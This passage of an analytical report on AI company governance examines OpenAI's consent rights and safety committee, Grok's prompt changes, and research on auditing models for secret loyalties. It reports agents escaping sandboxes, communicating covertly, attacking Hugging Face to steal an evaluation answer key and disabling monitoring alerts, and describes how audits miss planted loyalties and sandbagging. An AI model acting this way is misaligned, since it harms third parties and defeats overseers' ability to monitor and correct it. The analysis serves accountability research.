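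It is unclear whether OpenAI could have avoided this dependence. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money it needed. Molo suggested that OpenAI could have asked for donations instead, and pointed out that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that he could not have put much more than $200 billion, roughly the value of the nonprofit's present assets, into a charity. This does not fully answer Molo's point, because a smaller charity with its own money might have been better able to stand by its decision.

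The directors may also have lost because they explained the dismissal so badly. Even Murati, who had shared some of their concerns, pressed them for a fuller justification. More of the staff might have stood by them if they had published two or three documented examples. But the directors depended on Altman and his colleagues for much of what they knew. This delayed the dismissal and made such examples harder to collect and check, so the directors had little to show the staff.

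A reading less sympathetic to the board is that employees were right to resist it, because it was ready to risk the company over complaints it would not spell out. Either way, a right to dismiss someone is less effective when the people who must carry on without him do not accept the reasons.

### The four questions at OpenAI

Releasing ChatGPT, testing GPT-4 in India and deciding whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review were all product decisions. None involved selling the company, and U.S. Steel's ten consent rights, adapted to an AI developer, would not have required consent for any of them. A consent right over new releases would have covered ChatGPT, but if the leadership had told the holder as little as it told OpenAI's board, the holder would have learned of the breach from Twitter after the release.

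The directors got their information partly by chance and partly because colleagues chose to confide in them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which made it basically impossible for the board to oversee them. A simple partial remedy would have been for the safety committee to send each of its decisions straight to the directors, who could then have seen at once that it had approved one enhancement to GPT-4, not three. The India test would have been harder to catch because the committee had made no decision about it. To detect it, the directors would have needed a record of where models were running.

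OpenAI's directors also had duties, which Schizer described as care, loyalty and fidelity to the nonprofit's mission. These were too general to specify what a board must do on learning that a model has missed a review. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but this was so drastic that the board waited for a pattern to build up before doing it, and then nearly lost the company. A rule that any unreviewed model must be switched off until the committee has seen it would have been much less demanding for the directors and the staff. OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee has a similar power to halt a release.

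Nobody at the trial showed that Altman had used OpenAI's models to seek political power in the almost one year between ChatGPT's launch and his dismissal, or at any other time. The disputes were about products, safety reviews and his candour, so they are limited evidence about a coup. But this also makes the board's ignorance more worrying, because ChatGPT was a product the company was about to release to the public, while an executive with a private use for a model would try to hide it.

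## OpenAI since October 2025: consent rights beside a safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit whose directors had tried to remove Altman received something close to a golden share. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the business, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But it controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds and which let it appoint the company's directors and veto some of the company's decisions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can also halt the release of a model. OpenAI therefore has both an ownership veto and a body with power over its work.

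The consent rights and the safety committee are both part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities in their states. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity (Delaware News, 2025). She began her review in October 2024 and ended it a year later with a Statement of No Objection. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which Rob Bonta agreed not to object.

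The two documents largely match. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, compared them and pointed out only one difference, that California also wants notice before either headquarters leaves the state.

### What the Class N shares cover

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six decisions that the company, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, may not make without the Foundation's written approval. Paragraph 19 also requires the Foundation to notify California at least 21 days before it consents to certain changes, which only partly overlap with those six decisions.

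| Decision | Foundation's consent | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the corporate governance guidelines | yes | no |
| Change the mission in the charter | yes | yes |
| Sell or merge the company, or sell material assets | yes | only for a change of control |
| Issue more Class N shares | yes | not by itself |
| Create or issue other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B shares | yes | only if a charter change cuts the Class N rights |
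| Change the charter or bylaws in ways that hurt the Class N holder in particular | yes | only for material cuts made in the charter |
| Move either headquarters out of California | not on the list | yes |

Every item on OpenAI's list of consent rights concerns a transaction or the company's legal constitution. Unlike U.S. Steel's list, it doesn't cover operating matters such as prices, pay and plant closures. The closest item is the governance guidelines. If they included a rule on who may use an unreleased model, the company could not drop that rule without the Foundation's approval. But the consent right would not apply if an executive broke the rule, because breaking it doesn't amend the guidelines.

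California has only a right to information about these transactions. The Foundation must give the Attorney General all the material facts, and he may hire experts at its expense to study them. The memorandum gives him no express power to refuse a transaction, so he has to go to court if he objects. The clause on experts is also limited to these transactions, so it would not cover the cost of investigating how OpenAI's executives use its models.

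OpenAI's list of consent rights gives little support to the best argument for relying on a transaction veto, which was that leaders running a scheme inside an AI developer must eventually raise money and will then need consent. The right over new shares applies only to shares that carry a vote on directors, and OpenAI can authorise more Class B shares without asking. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Six months later, Not For Private Gain knew of nothing that had triggered the notice to California.

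Deals between the company and its leaders are also missing from the list. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip startup Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally own equity in Cerebras, the review reports. The memorandum leaves such conflicts to the company's policies and committees of independent directors.

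The Foundation's own board can also decide to give up the Foundation's shares, which would end its control of the company and its six consent rights. The list of events that require notice does not explicitly include giving up the shares, though doing so would presumably count as a change of control.

The Foundation also lacks exclusive control of the company's board. According to State AG Report's summary, Delaware's terms give the Foundation exclusive authority to appoint and remove directors, but California's wording gives it "sole" power only to appoint them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own people, but they could punish a director who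 had cost them money.

### A committee with a say over models

The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory committee with Altman among its members, according to OpenAI (2024). In September 2024 the nonprofit's board defined its authority by resolution. By the time of the memorandum, the SSC could already require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum preserves this power and requires the company and the Foundation to write into a contract the SSC's "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair is Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when OpenAI announced his appointment.

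When the company's directors deal with safety and security, its charter must require them to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This should help a director who wants to stop a profitable model, because the rule is a defense against the charge of neglecting investors. It is less help against a director who approves a dangerous model for profit, since that director can claim to have thought it was safe.

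The rule also leaves out lobbying, an omission that *Not For Private Gain* criticized in 2025. If an executive used a private model to win over legislators, that would look more like lobbying than a safety lapse.

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. But if the executives withhold something from the directors, he won't see it either, which is the same weakness the board's position had before 2023. Paragraph 13 may be more useful to him. It requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. A determined SSC could arguably use this to get its own engineers and have them read the records of internal use.

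The approval right comes from a contract between two bodies with nearly the same directors, who could agree to weaken it. They would have to send California any material amendment and give the state advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the state has no express veto over these changes either.

### Does "release" cover use inside the company?

Companies release models to customers, and giving one to twelve employees is not a release in the ordinary sense. If the SSC could halt only "the release of models or AI systems" (paragraph 11), it would have no power over an executive who misused a model inside the company.

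Paragraph 9 is broader. It puts the SSC in charge of overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and extends the approval right to the company's actions in that field. Training a model is plainly development, and running it on the company's own computers is arguably deployment. Even in paragraph 11, a halt is only the most drastic of the measures the SSC may require. It might ask for something milder for a model in internal use, such as monitoring or a limit on who can log in. (OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework does apply to internal models, although the framework it wrote for state law largely does not, according to Not For Private Gain.)

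The broad reading seems better, because under the narrow one the word "development" would add very little meaning. But the September 2024 resolution and the contract, which could settle the matter, are both secret. Under the memorandum, the approval right must also match the practice before the restructuring, which outsiders cannot see. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract language.

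Even on the broad reading, the company's action must relate to safety and security. The hypothetical chief executive whose private team used an unreleased model to weaken a regulator and study his own directors would never need the Foundation's consent as holder of the Class N shares. The SSC could claim authority over the model because of its hacking ability, but he might reply that what twelve trusted employees ask it is a business matter. The SSC would also have to find out that the team existed before it could dispute this.

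Halting a release can even help someone who hoards capabilities, because it lengthens the time in which only insiders have the model. The delay may still be right for public safety, but somebody needs to check what the insiders do in the meantime.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. In many other cases the SSC asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

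This is evidence that the SSC uses its power. Its requests for data also matter, because the company has to wait for the answer before it can release a model. The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, a model OpenAI began to deploy in September 2026, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026). But an executive who wants to keep a model for himself does not need release approval.

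The public does not know which models Kolter meant, when the SSC delayed them or why. The lack of pushback could mean that the executives accept the SSC's authority, or that the SSC has never asked for a major sacrifice.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and nobody has shown that an executive ordered the break-in or gained from it. The incident is therefore evidence about how soon overseers learn what models are doing, but not about whether leaders would misuse them.

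Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports, an independent investigation and press coverage. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments without free access to the internet. From 12 May, they exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

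On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Within days the agents found another way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted a weekend and involved over 17,000 actions. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems.

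In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a safety evaluation by stealing an answer key. They wrote three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so their account of the agents' purpose may be incomplete.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI realised only then, about a week after the attack, that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

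None of the six consent rights applied here, because OpenAI had not sold anything, issued shares or changed its charter. A power over releases would not have helped much either. One of the two models involved was still unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and it did its damage during a test.

### What the SSC knew

OpenAI has not said publicly when the SSC first heard about the message board, the June warning or the crashed server, or whether it heard about any of them before the attack. It did say in July that the SSC would oversee its investigation. By early September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about what he thought of its approach to safety, according to Syzov. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that "we paused"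 training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. That wording doesn't show whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved it or only learned of it.

OpenAI could not have told the SSC about the attack before OpenAI itself understood it. But its staff knew about the suspicious activity in June and the crash in July, and they carried on. If the broad reading of paragraph 9 is right, each decision to carry on was a decision about development, and the SSC was entitled to a say in it. If staff had been required to report every sandbox escape to the SSC within a day, the SSC would have had a chance to stop the evaluations before the agents reached Hugging Face.

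The California Attorney General's office might also have missed the whole episode. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and more often if needed, while members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The ten weeks from the first messages on 12 May to OpenAI's announcement on 21 July could have fallen between two quarterly meetings.

OpenAI's managers had good reason to want the agents caught, but they still learned of the attack from its victim. It is hard to say whether an executive's private project would be easier to discover. He would need other people's help, and they could talk to a director or a journalist, but he could also tell the security team that any unusual activity it noticed was authorised.

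### California goes to court

In May 2026, before the incident, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to reconsider his deal in light of the evidence at the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). After the incident, he opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and he sued on 16 November.

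Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed to its detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with his office.

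OpenAI disputes these allegations. According to press reports, they rest on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not on the memorandum. The subpoena let Bonta demand information about conduct inside the company when no transaction was planned, which the 21-day notice could not do. But he began after the harm, and he filed the suit almost four months after OpenAI's announcement.

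His complaint also cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Even with full access to the company's logs, an SSC would therefore need some way to tell whether they were complete.

### Part-time directors and a second outsider

Not For Private Gain argued in September that the SSC may lack the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, and it still had no chief executive.

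Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation's role differently at the Musk trial. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. Although it would be wasteful for the Foundation to build a second research laboratory, an SSC without its own staff has to get its facts from the people it oversees.

The overlap between the boards raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI defends it as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success together. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) claims that the structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The overlap has some merit, since directors who sit on the company's board will hear more about the business than outsiders would. But most of the people who decide whether the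 Foundation should consent to a deal have already considered it as directors of the company.

Not For Private Gain counted six directors, of the Foundation's ten at the time, who also had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that they joined in July. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so even a director who cared only about the charity would have some financial reason to favour speed.

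The memorandum required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI until 2021 on aligning AI with human interests and now advises the American government's centre for testing AI models. He joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement. Paragraph 14 calls for a "current" director, however, so a strict reader could object that one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. Either way, two of the Foundation's eleven directors now have no seat on the company's board, so its shareholders have no seat to take from them.

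In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify very little of the SSC's own work.

The company's first annual report on its mission could change this. Not For Private Gain has asked for it to cover when the SSC heard of each incident, what the committee did and what staff it has. The report was due around the end of October 2026, but none seems to have appeared by mid-November.

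OpenAI filed paperwork for a stock market listing in June but now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The company does not seem to have published a prospectus yet. A prospectus would normally describe the Class N shares, and it might show whether the SSC's contract will survive the listing.

The listing might also give the Foundation bargaining power. For example, the company would need the Foundation's consent to let new investors vote on directors. In return, the Foundation could ask for permanent staff for the SSC and access to the logs of internal use. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be on both sides of the negotiation.

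## Grok and the question of whom a model serves

Elon Musk controls xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and in less than a year he merged it with two of his other companies. An ownership veto could have covered both mergers, but not the times in 2025 when Grok's political answers leaned towards Musk's views or interests. Users noticed those answers within hours or days, but they would be much less likely to notice a secret loyalty, which somebody has hidden on purpose.

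### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and paid in shares. Musk announced the deal in a post on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025). He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Because he controlled both companies, he was in effect setting the price for both buyer and seller. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025) records that the law firm advised Musk, xAI and X. Outsiders had little to check the price against because private companies like these do not have to publish their finances (Ortutay, *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, 2025).

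SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). The deal valued the two companies together at $1.25 trillion and came ahead of a planned stock market listing (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). By then xAI's parent company had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

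Whether a veto would have covered these deals depends on its wording. U.S. Steel's clause on acquisitions covers only American businesses that compete with the company or its suppliers, and X was not an obvious competitor of xAI or its suppliers. The OpenAI Foundation's list would have worked better, since it covers mergers. A clause that applied only to a change of control might not have covered either deal, because Musk was in control before and after.

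xAI's history also supports part of the argument that a developer's leaders must sooner or later ask for consent. The company went through two large transactions in about ten months, the second while it was deep in debt. A veto holder could have approved the purchase of X only if xAI let an outsider see every change to Grok's instructions. There was already a reason to ask for this, because users had found a change that protected Musk about five weeks earlier.

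### What happened to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anyone with the right access can edit it in minutes, without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that Musk had no part in it. The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

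At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had posted about, in unrelated conversations. One user had asked only for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that users noticed the answers, which continued for several hours. xAI published an explanation on Thursday night, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

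xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification". It said somebody had circumvented its review of prompt changes, and it promised more checks on employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. But it did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

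The third episode involved Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Within days, users saw the model looking up Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. On this account, Grok used information about who had made it to choose which views to express. xAI said on 15 July that it had adjusted the prompt.

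Nobody has shown that Musk ordered any of this. The May answers were so clumsy that they embarrassed the company, which counts against a careful plan by its leadership. But xAI investigated itself, and outsiders had to rely on its account of the findings. An inspector with access to the log of prompt edits could have checked whose account made the change and asked that person who had wanted it.

xAI's new checks address employees who bypass the reviewers. They offer less protection against an owner, who can dismiss the reviewers or tell them what to approve. Publishing the prompts helps as long as the published text is the one in use. It would not have revealed the July behaviour, though, if xAI is right that no instruction caused it.

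The July behaviour also complicates auditing models for bias. If a model can come to favour its owner without anyone intending it, finding such a bias does not prove that a leader ordered it. To tell whether the bias was deliberate, an auditor would need the training data and probably the messages between the staff who chose that data.

A holder of the consent rights at U.S. Steel or OpenAI would have had no say in any of the three episodes. The public found out first each time because Grok was answering the public. The public also found out first about the sexualised images that Grok spread, which had brought xAI growing attention from regulators by February 2026. If a developer's executives gave a private model to their own staff, or planted a loyalty that appeared in only a few conversations, there would not be many users to notice.

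### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers study hidden loyalties by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Auditors with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies. With white-box access they can also examine the numbers inside the model as it works. They may also see the training data.

In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the automated system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that looked for the objective found it. The objective produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later use of a version of the model, which put chocolate into every recipe and asked for tips.

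Human teams can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal workings. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the data search and the internal tools were key to winning.

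*AuditBench* extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigates each model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same models to test a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained the add-on using hundreds of other models whose planted behaviours they knew. An auditor needs a model's weights to attach the add-on.

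*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the threat from a developer's leaders. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations.

| Auditor's access | Source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of investigations |
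| Chat and the best black-box tool | Sheshadri and colleagues | 58% of investigations |
| Chat and the best white-box tool before the add-on | Shenoy and colleagues | 44% of investigations |
| Chat and the add-on, which needs the weights | Shenoy and colleagues | 59% of investigations |
| Chat, training data and internal tools, one AI agent | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 13% of investigations |
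| The same, with the findings of many agents combined | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 42% of investigations |
| Fixed black-box tests, without knowing whom the model serves | Lamerton and Roger | 0% of answers |
| Fixed black-box tests, knowing whom it serves | Lamerton and Roger | 0–17% of answers, depending on model and test |

The percentages are not comparable across sources because the models, objectives and definitions of success differ. An agent with access to the training data did worse in Anthropic's game than an agent with only chat access did on *AuditBench*, but it was looking for a different and perhaps harder objective.

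Lamerton and Roger sampled 30 answers for each test, so the 17 per cent in the last row means five revealing answers. When they asked about the loyalty directly and named the politician, each of their four main models gave at least two revealing answers, while three further versions gave one or none. An auditor who knows whom to suspect and asks often enough therefore has some chance of detecting the loyalty.

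Few people at an AI developer are obvious suspects. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible trigger, with perhaps 20 automated audits for each. With 200 triggers, that would take 20,000 audits for five executives and two million for 500 public figures. The audits could still miss a loyalty whose trigger isn't on the list, or one that a leader planted to benefit an ally whom nobody thought to test.

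### Does more access help?

The evidence is mixed on whether auditors do better when they can see inside a model. On *AuditBench*, the best tools were black-box ones that had a second model write many varied prompts. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on scored 59 per cent in their own comparison, against 53 for the next best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for the best black-box tool, which would make the two nearly equal.

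Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. With chat alone, the agent recognised a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts on one model. A tool that picks out concepts from the model's internal activity raised this to eight. In other cases such tools misled the agent. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22 per cent. False confessions would be serious in a real audit, because the next step might be to accuse a chief executive.

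*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) found the same unevenness in medical models with planted biases. Internal tools helped auditors find biases about race, but one of the tools made biases about age harder to find. There is no reason to think a loyalty to a person would be easier to find than either kind of bias.

Inspecting the training data may work better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random samples from each of several datasets. Planted examples made up five of the seven samples it rated most suspicious in one dataset, three of five in another, and one of three in a third. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might get past such a check. Still, one suspicious sample would be enough to start an investigation, whereas black-box auditors found nothing unless someone told them whom the model served.

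Comparisons with earlier versions of a model might help too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. To imitate outside evaluators, they worked without the training data and were not allowed to try to work out which original model each one came from. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten methods they tried could reliably identify the sandbagging models. A law or contract could give real evaluators what these auditors lacked, including the version of a model from before its last round of training.

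Auditors may also find a model's odd behaviours without finding the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried their add-on on a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. The model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 odd behaviours with the add-on, compared with two without it, but never the underlying objective. An auditor could likewise learn that a model rates one executive's business plans unusually highly without discovering that it serves him. That finding would still be useful, because the auditor could ask the company to explain it.

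These experiments could overstate or understate what auditors of a frontier model would achieve. Researchers planted the behaviours in fairly small models by narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty the developer builds in throughout training. Success on *AuditBench* varied with the training method, from 51 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22 per cent for the hardest. On the other hand, the agent that produced those figures ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and stopped after a fixed amount of work. A well-funded inspectorate could use stronger agents and run them longer.

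A more basic difference is that researchers who set up an auditing game want a fair test, while a leader with something to hide would choose which model and which data the inspectors saw. Inspectors would need to confirm for themselves that the model they tested was the one the company was running, and that the training data was complete. An ownership veto does not give them the legal and contractual access to do this.

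### Rules that apply to the developer too

The opposite approach is to train a model openly to refuse to help anyone, including its developer, seize power illegitimately. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI makes a more general promise in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI rules out using them for mass surveillance or to erode people's participation in civic life.

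Forethought recommended rules of this kind in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. It proposed that AI systems follow the law, and that systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Human engineers can refuse such requests, and the rule for AI research systems is meant to preserve the chance of refusal when models replace those engineers.

These rules could be effective while a company's leaders have no plan to seize power. Once staff have trained the refusals into a model, an executive who is later tempted would first have to remove them, probably with other people's help. Forethought similarly argues, about safeguards in general, that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

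But the leaders also control the training. They can change a published rule, or leave it in place and train the next model differently. They may not need a new model, because developers keep versions without the usual refusals for research. These are usually called "helpful-only" models, and *AuditBench*, some of whose authors work at Anthropic, used a helpful-only Claude to prepare its experiment. This use is legitimate, and safety research would be harder without it. An executive with access to the same version could ask for things the public Claude would refuse. Forethought therefore advises companies to secure models that lack guardrails even against their own senior executives, though it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes.

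Another weakness of refusals is that they may not warn anyone. An engineer who refuses to build a secret loyalty into a model can tell a director about the order. If a model only declines, the executive can reword the request or try another model without anyone else knowing. The refusal can't alert anyone else unless someone outside the executive's control reads the logs.

Illegitimate requests can also be hard for a model to identify. A request to plan a coup is easy to classify, but a request for arguments against a new regulation, or for a summary of how each director is likely to vote, could come from any well-run company. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest managers, while accepting them all would greatly help the chief executive with the private team. He could also split his project into questions that each look innocent.

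Outside checking would make the rules harder to evade. Inspectors could send requests that seem to come from the company's leaders to the models that staff use, including unreleased ones, and see whether the models refuse. They could also compare the published rules with the training data and the current system prompt. They would need a list of every version without refusals and of the people who can use it. Even a simple record of changes to Grok's prompt, copied automatically to someone outside xAI, would have settled some of the questions that the company left open in May.

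An ownership veto could protect the text of these rules, as it protects OpenAI's governance guidelines, but it would not make anyone follow them. A leader who wanted the model's help in secret would have no reason to delete the rule against illegitimate power. He could use a private version of the model that did not follow the rule, while the published rule made the company look safer than it was.

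## Models kept inside the company

xAI had released Grok, so users were able to catch it favouring Musk. Before a release, only the developer's own people can notice such behaviour. They may use a model for months before customers get it, and some models never reach customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Most of the researchers who wrote it work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them.

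### Why outsiders see so little

When a company launches a model, customers report its faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces none of these signals. Outsiders therefore depend on what the company decides to tell them about the model.

Internal deployment may have no definite start date. Engineers testing a new model can start giving it real work, and can keep training it and connecting it to other systems while they use it. A public model tends to change in steps because customers want stable versions, but employees can work with a model that changes every few days. If an inspector asked which models were in internal use, even an accurate list could be out of date within a week.

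The internal version may also behave very differently from the public one. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, and add filters and limits on use. Staff often work with models that have fewer safeguards, including helpful-only versions. They can let a model run code on the company's servers, change experimental software or start training runs, which no customer could do. Some employees can also rewrite the model's instructions. The company has good reasons to allow this, since it knows its employees and needs the work done. But an auditor who tests the public version learns little about what an executive could do with the internal one.

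Stix and colleagues expect companies to have increasingly strong incentives to keep models internal. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that does their work helps a company build the next model sooner. Releasing a model also shows competitors what the company can do. Stix and colleagues think developers may use some of the most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service, and that a company could gain a great deal of power this way without anyone detecting it.

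So far, AI companies have still found it worthwhile to sell to customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These releases count against the prediction that companies will stop selling their best models, but they don't show how much better the unreleased models are.

Apollo's primer recommends that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, and set up a team and a board to supervise this. They would also describe the model's capabilities to government agencies before internal use begins. The weakness for present purposes is that the recommendations are addressed to the companies, so the leaders would be choosing their own supervisors. A regulator has a different problem, which Kwon and Casper describe as circular: it needs information to oversee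 internal use, but only oversight could compel the company to provide that information. (Some states now make developers report on internal use.)

### Claude Mythos Preview

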